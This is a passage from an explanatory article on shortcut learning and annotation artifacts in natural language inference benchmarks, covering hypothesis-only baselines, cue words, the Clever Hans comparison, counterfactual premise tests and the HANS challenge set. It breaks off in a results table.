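# Shortcut learning and annotation artifacts in natural language understanding benchmarks

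## What these benchmarks test and what a shortcut is

In machine learning, shortcut learning means that a model does well on a test by following a rule that happens to work on the test's data but fails elsewhere. The best-known cases in language come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups found that models with high scores on language understanding benchmarks could get many answers from patterns that the question writers had accidentally left in the wording. The findings changed how researchers build tests, and critics of AI took them as evidence that the models understood little. Others replied that such findings also lead people to underrate the models. How much of this applies to the large language models of 2026 is a separate question, because those models are trained and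 tested differently.

### Natural language inference

Many of the early cases concern natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to take the premise as given and judge whether the hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Each item comes with the correct answer, called its label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

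| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral | Plausible, but nothing in the premise bears on her reasons. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction | Selling means taking money. |

Researchers in the 2010s were interested in NLI, despite its small scope, because it tests language understanding with few other demands. Translation, dialogue and question answering also depend on understanding language, but Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, point out that a system for any of these must also solve another hard problem, such as producing a long structured output. If the system fails, it is hard to tell which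 part failed. An NLI system only has to output one of three labels, so most of the remaining difficulty should lie in working out what the sentences mean, including their quantifiers, pronouns, tenses and ambiguities. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, also cited the central role of entailment and contradiction in semantics, the study of meaning.

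*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) collects several stronger claims about NLI. Condoravdi and colleagues argued in 2003 that it is a necessary measure for any system of language understanding. Goldberg wrote in 2017 that solving it perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". Nangia and colleagues wrote the same year that a system needs to handle "nearly the full complexity" of understanding to do well at it.

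These claims are not equally strong. Goldberg's depends mostly on the word "perfectly", and no system was close to perfect. MacCartney and Manning were more careful in 2008, when they called mastery of open-domain inference "a necessary (if not sufficient)" condition, a line that *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) quotes. Only the claim by Nangia and colleagues supports inferring a broad ability from a good score, and only if there is no easier way to get the dataset's items right. Psychologists would call this a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it does.

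### How a benchmark produces a score

The two most important datasets here are the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, and its successor MultiNLI, from Williams and colleagues. Both teams hired crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. For each premise, a worker wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The premises in SNLI came from photo captions, while those in MultiNLI came from ten kinds of written and spoken English.

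Bowman and colleagues split their benchmark into 550,152 pairs for training a model, 10,000 for tuning it and 10,000 for testing it. No caption appears in more than one part, so a model cannot succeed on the test by memorizing the training pairs. A model's accuracy is the share of test pairs it labels correctly.

An accuracy means little without something to compare it with. The majority-class baseline is the score for always giving the commonest label; on SNLI that is about 34%, because each worker wrote one hypothesis per label. For a human baseline, the SNLI team had four further workers label each test pair and took the majority of all five votes as the correct, or "gold", label. Individual workers agreed with the gold label 89.0% of the time. (That is slightly generous to the workers, since each one's own vote helped to decide the majority.)

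So SNLI had a scale from 34% to about 89%, and by 2016 the system in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* had reached 88.0%. Williams and colleagues gave the small remaining gap as one reason for building MultiNLI. In 2017 they attributed the small gap to photo captions being too simple and too similar, and did not suggest that the hypotheses might reveal the labels.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model at the centre of several later cases. The Google team first pre-trained a neural network on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words. They picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence had followed another in the source. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, adding a small output layer and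 adjusting all of the network's weights by training on labelled examples of that task.

The larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI with three passes through about 392,000 labelled pairs, scored 86.7%, two points below the 88.7% rate at which individual annotators matched the gold labels. A single pool of 387 workers had produced the dataset, so the model could learn any habit they shared in writing false sentences during training and use it again on the test.

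Prompting a large language model, unlike fine-tuning, leaves its weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it by putting an instruction into its input, often with 10 to 100 worked examples. They argued for prompting partly by citing the study by Gururangan and colleagues as a reason to think that fine-tuned models' scores exaggerate what those models can do. They also argued that an instruction without examples avoids accidental patterns unless those patterns are also widespread in the pre-training text.

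That argument holds for the habits of the people who wrote one dataset, but other problems remain. Pre-training text from the web may contain the benchmark's own items, which is called contamination. Brown and colleagues found a few datasets where it could have inflated GPT-3's results. The worked examples in a prompt can also contain a misleading pattern. *Inverse Scaling (2023)* describes a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. In the worked examples, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. The smaller models of that time answered more or less at random, while larger ones judged the bet by its outcome and consistently got the test questions wrong.

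### Artifact, cue and shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues gave the name "annotation artifact" to a pattern that a dataset's collection method leaves in the data. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can add "not" to a true one, as somebody did for the woman with the bamboo sticks. Gururangan and colleagues stress that such artifacts don't make any individual example incorrect. The problem is that the sample as a whole contains too many contradictions of one kind.

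A cue is the surface feature that such a pattern makes informative, here the word "not". Cues can also arise without annotators. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass because that is where they live, so grass predicts "cow". Not every regularity is a fault. If a model rejects a hypothesis because of something it has learned about the world, Poliak and colleagues allow that this may count as part of understanding language, though it misses the point of NLI. They worry about regularities that exist only in the dataset.

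Artifacts and cues are properties of the data that anyone can find by counting words, without running a model, whereas a shortcut is a property of a model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. An example is "If the hypothesis contains 'not', answer contradiction". A cue in the data makes a shortcut possible, but showing that a given model uses it requires a further experiment.

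Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer went with shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to rely on position. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not have taken this shortcut, because its design keeps it from using position in that way.

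At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by corner, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect shape to be the right rule, but nothing in the pictures makes it so. Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible rules as nested sets. Some of all conceivable rules fit the training data, some of those also fit new data from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the source changes. An ordinary test set can reveal overfitting, where a rule fits only the training data, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because a shortcut works on everything from that source.

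On any test, the scores of two rules can differ by no more than the share of items on which they give different answers. If the intended rule and the shortcut disagree on 2% of the items a source produces, a test set from that source will separate them by about two points at most, and making the set larger will not raise that limit. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to find or write items on which they often disagree. A test set built for that purpose is called a challenge set.

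A test set drawn from new genres can still contain the same shortcuts as the training set. Half of MultiNLI's test data comes from genres that are absent from its training set, and Williams and colleagues called this half "mismatched". The strongest model they tried in 2017 scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. The model may have learned something general about inference. But only the premises had really changed, because workers wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions in every genre. A model that relied on cues from those instructions would also score about the same on both halves.

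### Clever Hans

Shortcut learning is usually compared to the case of Hans, a horse in Berlin. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, gave him school lessons for four years, and by 1904 Hans was tapping out answers to questions about arithmetic, dates and music in front of large crowds. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. That September, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none. It had not set out to decide whether Hans could think, but many people took its report as confirmation that he could.

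*Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments he ran that autumn. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans correctly tapped the number printed on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody else could see the card. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or stubbornness could not explain the difference. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total.

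Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, the horse answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Earlier testers had used blinders that were too small, and Hans had looked around the edge, so they wrongly concluded that he needed no visual help.

The signal turned out to be a head movement. People who asked Hans a question bent forward very slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly without their knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Asked for three plus four, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst stayed bent until then.

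Benjamin Heinzerling applied the comparison to language benchmarks in 2019, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, and the methods correspond well. Concealing the answer from the questioner removes the cue but keeps the question. Having the questioner stay bent until Hans has tapped 20 times sets the cue against the right answer, as a challenge set does. Pfungst also came across the reverse check, which presents the cue without the question: Hans would start tapping whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note, though nobody had asked anything. Von Osten rewarded right answers with bread and carrots regardless of how Hans had produced them, and training on labels likewise corrects a model's answers regardless of how it reached them.

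The comparison to Clever Hans is less reliable as a judgment of what a model can do. Hans got the entire answer from his cue and could answer almost nothing without it. A "not" in a hypothesis only makes some labels more likely than others, and a model that relies on it may still handle many items in the intended way. The comparison fits when the model's score drops to chance once the cues are removed, as it did in the BERT experiment that Heinzerling was writing about. If the model keeps much of its accuracy, the experiment doesn't show that it is a Clever Hans.

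Hans also took his cue from a person in front of him, whereas a benchmark's cues are already in the text. Geirhos and colleagues give a closer parallel, which they heard only by word of mouth from a colleague. Some laboratory rats seemed able to distinguish subtly different colours on the walls of a maze, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were using the smell of the paint that the experimenters themselves had applied.

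## Predicting the label without the premise in SNLI and MultiNLI

Deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should require reading the premise. In 2018, three groups trained classifiers on only the hypotheses and labels. On SNLI, these classifiers got between 63% and 69% of the test items right, about twice the score for always choosing the most common label. Researchers call a model given only part of each item a partial-input baseline. A hypothesis-only baseline is an NLI model given the hypothesis without the premise.

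### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

About 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI from photo captions, without seeing the photos. Bowman and colleagues illustrated what they meant by a true, a possible and a false sentence with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors," the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch." A help page told workers not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, which a few had done, but workers could still reuse the same method of writing sentences.

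Gururangan and colleagues think that this example primed the workers. Its true caption replaces dogs with animals, mentions the outdoors and omits the number, and the workers used "animal" and "outdoors" unusually often in their own true captions. Its possible caption adds a purpose, as do many of the workers' neutral captions. This explanation is plausible, but every worker saw the same example, so there is no comparison group. Some of these words would probably have appeared anyway, since "animal" is the obvious generalization of "dog".

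The Story Cloze task provides better evidence that the instructions affect the wording. In this task, a system reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two endings. The same worker wrote the right and wrong endings for each story, and nine simple baselines scored near chance. But Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple linear classifier that chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without seeing the story. The best system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher. The classifier used the ending's length, short word sequences and four-character sequences. Wrong endings were slightly shorter and used more negative words, such as "hates".

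Schwartz and colleagues also compared sensible endings by workers who had written the whole story with sensible endings by workers who had been given the first four sentences and added a fifth. A classifier told the two apart 68.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both kinds of ending made sense, so the difference probably came from the writing task.

For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions, each with examples suited to its genres, but kept the task the same. One resulting pattern they noticed was that 48% of the pairs containing a negation were contradictions. Their models did slightly better on those pairs than on the rest. They suspected that the models were using negation to predict contradiction.

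### Which words give the label away

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

| Test set | Always the commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
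| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier lost less than two points on genres absent from its training data, as one would expect if the cues come from the instructions.

A classifier could score about 67% on SNLI by using cues to label half of the items correctly and guessing among the three labels on the other half, because about a third of the guesses would be right by chance. The score therefore does not show that cues determine the label for two thirds of the items.

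To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{label})}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were independent. If they are independent, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions gives a fraction of 3, the maximum.

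This formula alone would rank rare words highest, since a word that occurs five times can easily fall under one label by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each label. A word with five occurrences, all in contradictions, then has counts of 105, 100 and 100, and its fraction falls from 3 to about 1.03. A word with 3,000 occurrences, all in contradictions, still has a fraction of about 2.8.

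| Label | Typical words in SNLI | Typical words in MultiNLI | Likely habit of the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | some, something, sometimes, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many, most | Add a detail, a reason or a superlative |
| contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | never, no, nothing | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

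"Sleeping" is useful to a worker in a hurry because it contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Workers probably used "cat" in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. Poliak and colleagues found the same habits with a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. PMI is the logarithm of this share divided by the label's overall frequency, so apart from the added counts, the two measures rank the words for a given label in the same order. Workers also wrote social stereotypes into the hypotheses, as Rudinger and colleagues had shown in 2017.

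None of these words is common enough to explain the classifier's score by itself, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues. Of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI, the most frequent occurs in only 3.2% of contradictions.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot use this overlap because it isn't given the premise.

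### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much of the leading NLI systems' accuracy came from such cues. They divided each test set into Easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier answered correctly, and Hard items, which it got wrong. They trained three systems on the ordinary training data and scored them on both parts. The systems were DAM, DIIN and ESIM, which was introduced in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*. All three are neural networks that compare the words of the premise and hypothesis.

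| System | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | SNLI full | MultiNLI Easy | MultiNLI Hard | MultiNLI full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 55.8% | 72.0% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 59.3% | 74.1% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 64.1% | 77.0% |

(The MultiNLI columns are for the genres seen in training.)

ESIM's overall score on SNLI is the average of its scores on the Easy and Hard items, weighted by the number of each. About 67% of the items are Easy and 33% are Hard, so the weighted average is 0.67 × 92.6 + 0.33 × 71.3 ≈ 85.6%, close to the reported 85.8%.

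Gururangan and colleagues wrote that the bulk of the systems' success came from the Easy items. This is true, but mostly because those items make up 67% of the test. A system that never used a cue and did equally well on Easy items and the rest would get 67% of its correct answers from Easy items. ESIM got about 72% of its correct answers from them (62.0 out of 85.6).

The 21-point gap between Easy and Hard is more informative, but it is difficult to interpret because the Hard items are the ones fastText misclassified. A system that followed exactly the same cues as fastText would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. ESIM scored 71.3% on Hard, so it must also have used something else, most obviously the premise.

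On many Hard items the cues point to the wrong label, so a system that gives them any weight will do worse on these items than it would on sentences with no cues. Its true ability probably lies between the two scores. Hard items may also be difficult for other reasons. Annotators disagree about some SNLI pairs, and if a label is wrong, a classifier that makes the sensible guess will put the pair in the Hard part. Gururangan and colleagues do not report how people did on the two parts. The gap is therefore good evidence that cues raised the systems' scores, but it doesn't measure the increase.

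Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, independently made the same kind of split. He used a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from the training data how likely each word is under each label, multiplies these probabilities for the words in the hypothesis, and picks the label with the highest product. It scored 63.3% on SNLI. A simple neural network that was also given the premise scored 87.8% on the items naive Bayes had classified correctly and 57.8% on the rest. A better network had a smaller gap, with scores of 90.1% and 65.6%. Among the three systems that Gururangan and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones also had smaller gaps on both datasets.

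Gururangan and colleagues explain why discarding the Easy items would not repair the dataset, and suggest balancing the cues across labels instead. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels. The Easy items also contain real inferences that a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

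### Ten datasets made in different ways

If the cues come from people writing sentences on request, datasets made in other ways should have fewer cues. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only neural network on each of ten NLI datasets, which they sorted into three groups. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. In judged datasets, the sentence pairs came from rules, programs or existing text, and people supplied only the labels. In recast datasets, researchers automatically converted material from another language task.

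| Group | Dataset | Subject | Pairs | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | photo captions | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | ten genres | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| Judged | SciTail | school science | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Judged | JOCI | how likely a statement is | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Judged | SICK | rewritten captions | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
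| Judged | MPE | four captions as premise | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Judged | ADD-1 | adding an adjective | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Recast | SPR | properties of things in an event | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| Recast | FN+ | paraphrases | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Recast | DPR | what a pronoun refers to | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and tied with that baseline on four. The MultiNLI scores are for the development set, since its test labels are not public. The gain was largest on SNLI, at 35 points, but Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by how the datasets were built. On SPR, where no one wrote the hypotheses by hand, the gain was 21 points, and the network beat the best published result, 80.6%, which came from a system that used both sentences.

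The reasons differed as well. In SPR, a model can tell that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false just by knowing what experts and campaigns are. In FN+, the false hypotheses often came from swapping in a word that did not fit, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The network had apparently learned to spot this bad grammar. In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses it had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly called not entailed.

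The four ties call for caution because they occurred on the four smallest datasets. In each case, the network always predicted the most common label. The datasets may have had no cues, or a few thousand examples may have been too few to learn them from.

The same doubt applies to Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI and SICK. Both datasets draw largely on the same kind of photo captions and have similar vocabulary, but people wrote the SNLI hypotheses freely, while the SICK sentences were produced by rules for rewriting captions. His naive Bayes classifier did far better than always guessing the most common label on SNLI, but only matched that baseline on SICK. He suggested that this was because of how the sentences were composed. That fits the other evidence, but he had only 4,500 training pairs for SICK, compared with about 550,000 for SNLI.

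### When the baseline fails

SICK also shows that a dataset can be full of cues even if a hypothesis-only baseline does poorly on it. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, reported on a competition in which 18 teams predicted entailment on SICK. They complained that some teams had exploited patterns in the data that didn't help in understanding sentences. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, described the winning system and tested its parts separately. Used alone, a check for "not", "no" or "nobody" in either sentence identified 86.4% of the contradictions, while the complete system identified 77.0%.

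The check uses both sentences, but a hypothesis-only model is given just one. Other cues in SICK also appear only when the two sentences are compared. When Lai and Hockenmaier combined the share of words the sentences have in common with a count of opposites, such as "sit" and "stand", their system correctly labeled 82.6% of the entailment pairs and 83.6% of the neutral pairs.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) argues that a low partial-input score means only that the model tested did not find a usable pattern in the part of the input it was given. Researchers had begun to treat low scores as a sign that a dataset was sound. To demonstrate the problem, Feng and colleagues built two deliberately flawed versions of SNLI.

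In one, they copied every item three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. The hypothesis is now worthless as a guide, since each one occurs equally often with every label, and no hypothesis-only model can beat chance. A model that sees the premise can simply read off the answer. A premise-only baseline would catch this, so in the other version they hid the label in both sentences. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination identified the label:

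| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. A model that uses both can predict it correctly every time without understanding the sentences.

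Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden patterns in the real SNLI. They trained BERT on the hypothesis alone and got 70.1% accuracy. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The extra word therefore cut the error rate by 15%, from 29.9% to 25.4%. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." and the extra word was "camera". The new model correctly answered contradiction, because children in captions that end in "camera" tend to be smiling at the camera.

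Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a person. That is fair for "camera", but less clear for another of their examples. There, the hypothesis says a boy is playing with toys, and the extra word is "train". The premise was about a toy train, so the word is real evidence. Some of the 15% may therefore be crude inference rather than a shortcut. The logical point doesn't depend on the exact figure, and SICK had already provided a real case.

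### Whether models ignore the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline's success does not show whether models given both sentences ignore the premise, because the baseline is a different model. By 2026 researchers took this for granted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, treats a successful partial-input baseline as proof only that a cue exists. To test whether a judge follows the cue, the experiment moves the cue within the same record and leaves the error in place.

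In 2018, Tsuchiya tested two trained NLI models more directly by replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. They still scored 54.1% and 48.6%, well above chance, so they had learned cues from the hypothesis. But the models had never seen a blank premise in training, so their behaviour on one may be a poor guide to their behaviour on a real premise. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject this kind of test for that reason in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*.

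A better method is to keep one part of the item and change the other so that the right answer changes. Researchers on questions about images had already done this. In the original version of a dataset called VQA, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had mostly asked about things that they could see in the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, reported that a model with no access to the images scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the best model that had it. They asked workers to find, for each question, a similar image with a different answer. A model that sees only the question must get one of the two wrong. When they added these new images to the test, the best model fell to 54.2%. It had been relying partly on the questions, but it still beat the model without images by almost 13 points. (Hiding the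 question and showing only the answer choices is a related test, which researchers later used on multiple-choice exams.)

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did the equivalent for SNLI. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pre-training, scored 70% when they trained it on hypotheses alone and 91% when they trained it on complete pairs. They then picked test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since these were likely to contain cues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she is walking the ox through a green field, contradicts this. The new premise, in which she sits on the ox as it carries her through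 the Sahara, entails it.

A model that only follows cues in the hypothesis will keep its old answer and get the new item wrong. They wrote 50 such items for each of the six possible changes of label, and one of them checked the other's work without seeing the intended label. The full RoBERTa model's accuracy on the new items was as follows:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
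|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is about 73%, far above what a model could get by ignoring the premise. The word-counting model, which saw both sentences, got only 16%, so the edits had not made the new labels obvious from the vocabulary. RoBERTa got about 75% on another 300 items from a related task, in which an added sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline should serve as a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise. One has to test the model to find out whether it is.

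The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is a little too strong. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% on ordinary items to 73% on the edited ones. When an edit changed the correct label from neutral to entailment, the model was right less than half the time, mostly because it still predicted neutral. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and to contain an added detail, so the model may still have been following those cues. These items may also be harder, since the premise has to support every detail in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger say that the model overcomes the artifacts "in many, but not all, cases".

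Elazar and colleagues automated the change so they could test more models and datasets. They replaced each premise with one taken at random from another item. A random premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct answer becomes neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its answer on items it had first labelled entailment or contradiction. Fine-tuned models did so in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset, but in only 47% to 82% on MultiNLI, depending on the model.

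This seems to contradict Srikanth and Rudinger, but the two studies used different NLI data. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its captions are so alike. When they checked 50 random pairs by hand, only 70% were neutral, since two captions about "a man" can easily contradict each other. The studies also changed the premises differently. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises still describe the same scene as the hypothesis, as in training, while Elazar and colleagues' random premises produce pairs unlike any in the training data. A model might use relevant premises well and still handle irrelevant ones badly.

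The strength of the baseline was a poor predictor of how often models with the full input changed their answers. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models did even better than on MultiNLI, relative to always giving the most common answer, yet full-input models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem either. When Elazar and colleagues put nine worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose, but the share of cases in which it changed its answer fell from 93% to 62%.

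To fix the problem, Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data for T5-large. The model then changed its answer in 99.7% of cases when the premise was replaced with a random one, up from 71.5%, while its accuracy on the ordinary items stayed at 89.3%. This again shows that two versions of a model can have the same benchmark score and differ greatly in how they treat the premise. But even 99.7% does not prove that the new version understood the premises. Random pairs share few words, and Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can do almost perfectly on this test just by checking whether the two sentences have words in common.

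## HANS and the lexical overlap heuristic

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences. One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned this rule. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set in which the rule gives the wrong answer on half of the items. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but much worse than random guessing on that half of HANS.

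### Three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues tested for three rules of this kind, which they call heuristics. In the examples, an arrow separates the premise from the hypothesis.

| Heuristic | When it answers "entailment" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The judge called the lawyer. → The lawyer called the judge. |
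| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

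The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap.

Training on MultiNLI rewards all three heuristics. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so a model that follows this heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies. The subsequence heuristic has 1,274 supporting examples and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent heuristic has 1,004 and 58. This imbalance is consistent with the workers' habit of trimming the premise to get a true sentence.

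Even the 261 counterexamples may not do much to discourage a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut, which is to predict "contradiction" when a negation disappears. That leaves 128 counterexamples in a training set of 392,702 examples. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

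If the test items resemble the training items, about one in 1,500 contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic. Getting all of those wrong would lower a model's accuracy on the ordinary test by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### How McCoy and colleagues built HANS

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which the heuristic gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 items from each template by filling in different words, for a total of 30,000. The items have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, but most readers would assume otherwise. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

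HANS uses nouns and verbs that make sense in almost any combination, such as doctors, lawyers and actors seeing and helping one another. This keeps models from rejecting a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as they could with "The book read the student" if the premise said that a student read a book.

As the other control, McCoy and colleagues used a verb only if it occurred at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in every construction the item required. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can learn this only if its training data includes "believed" followed by a whole clause.

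"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree, which shows how a sentence's phrases fit together. BERT was the strongest model on MultiNLI at the time.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
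|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
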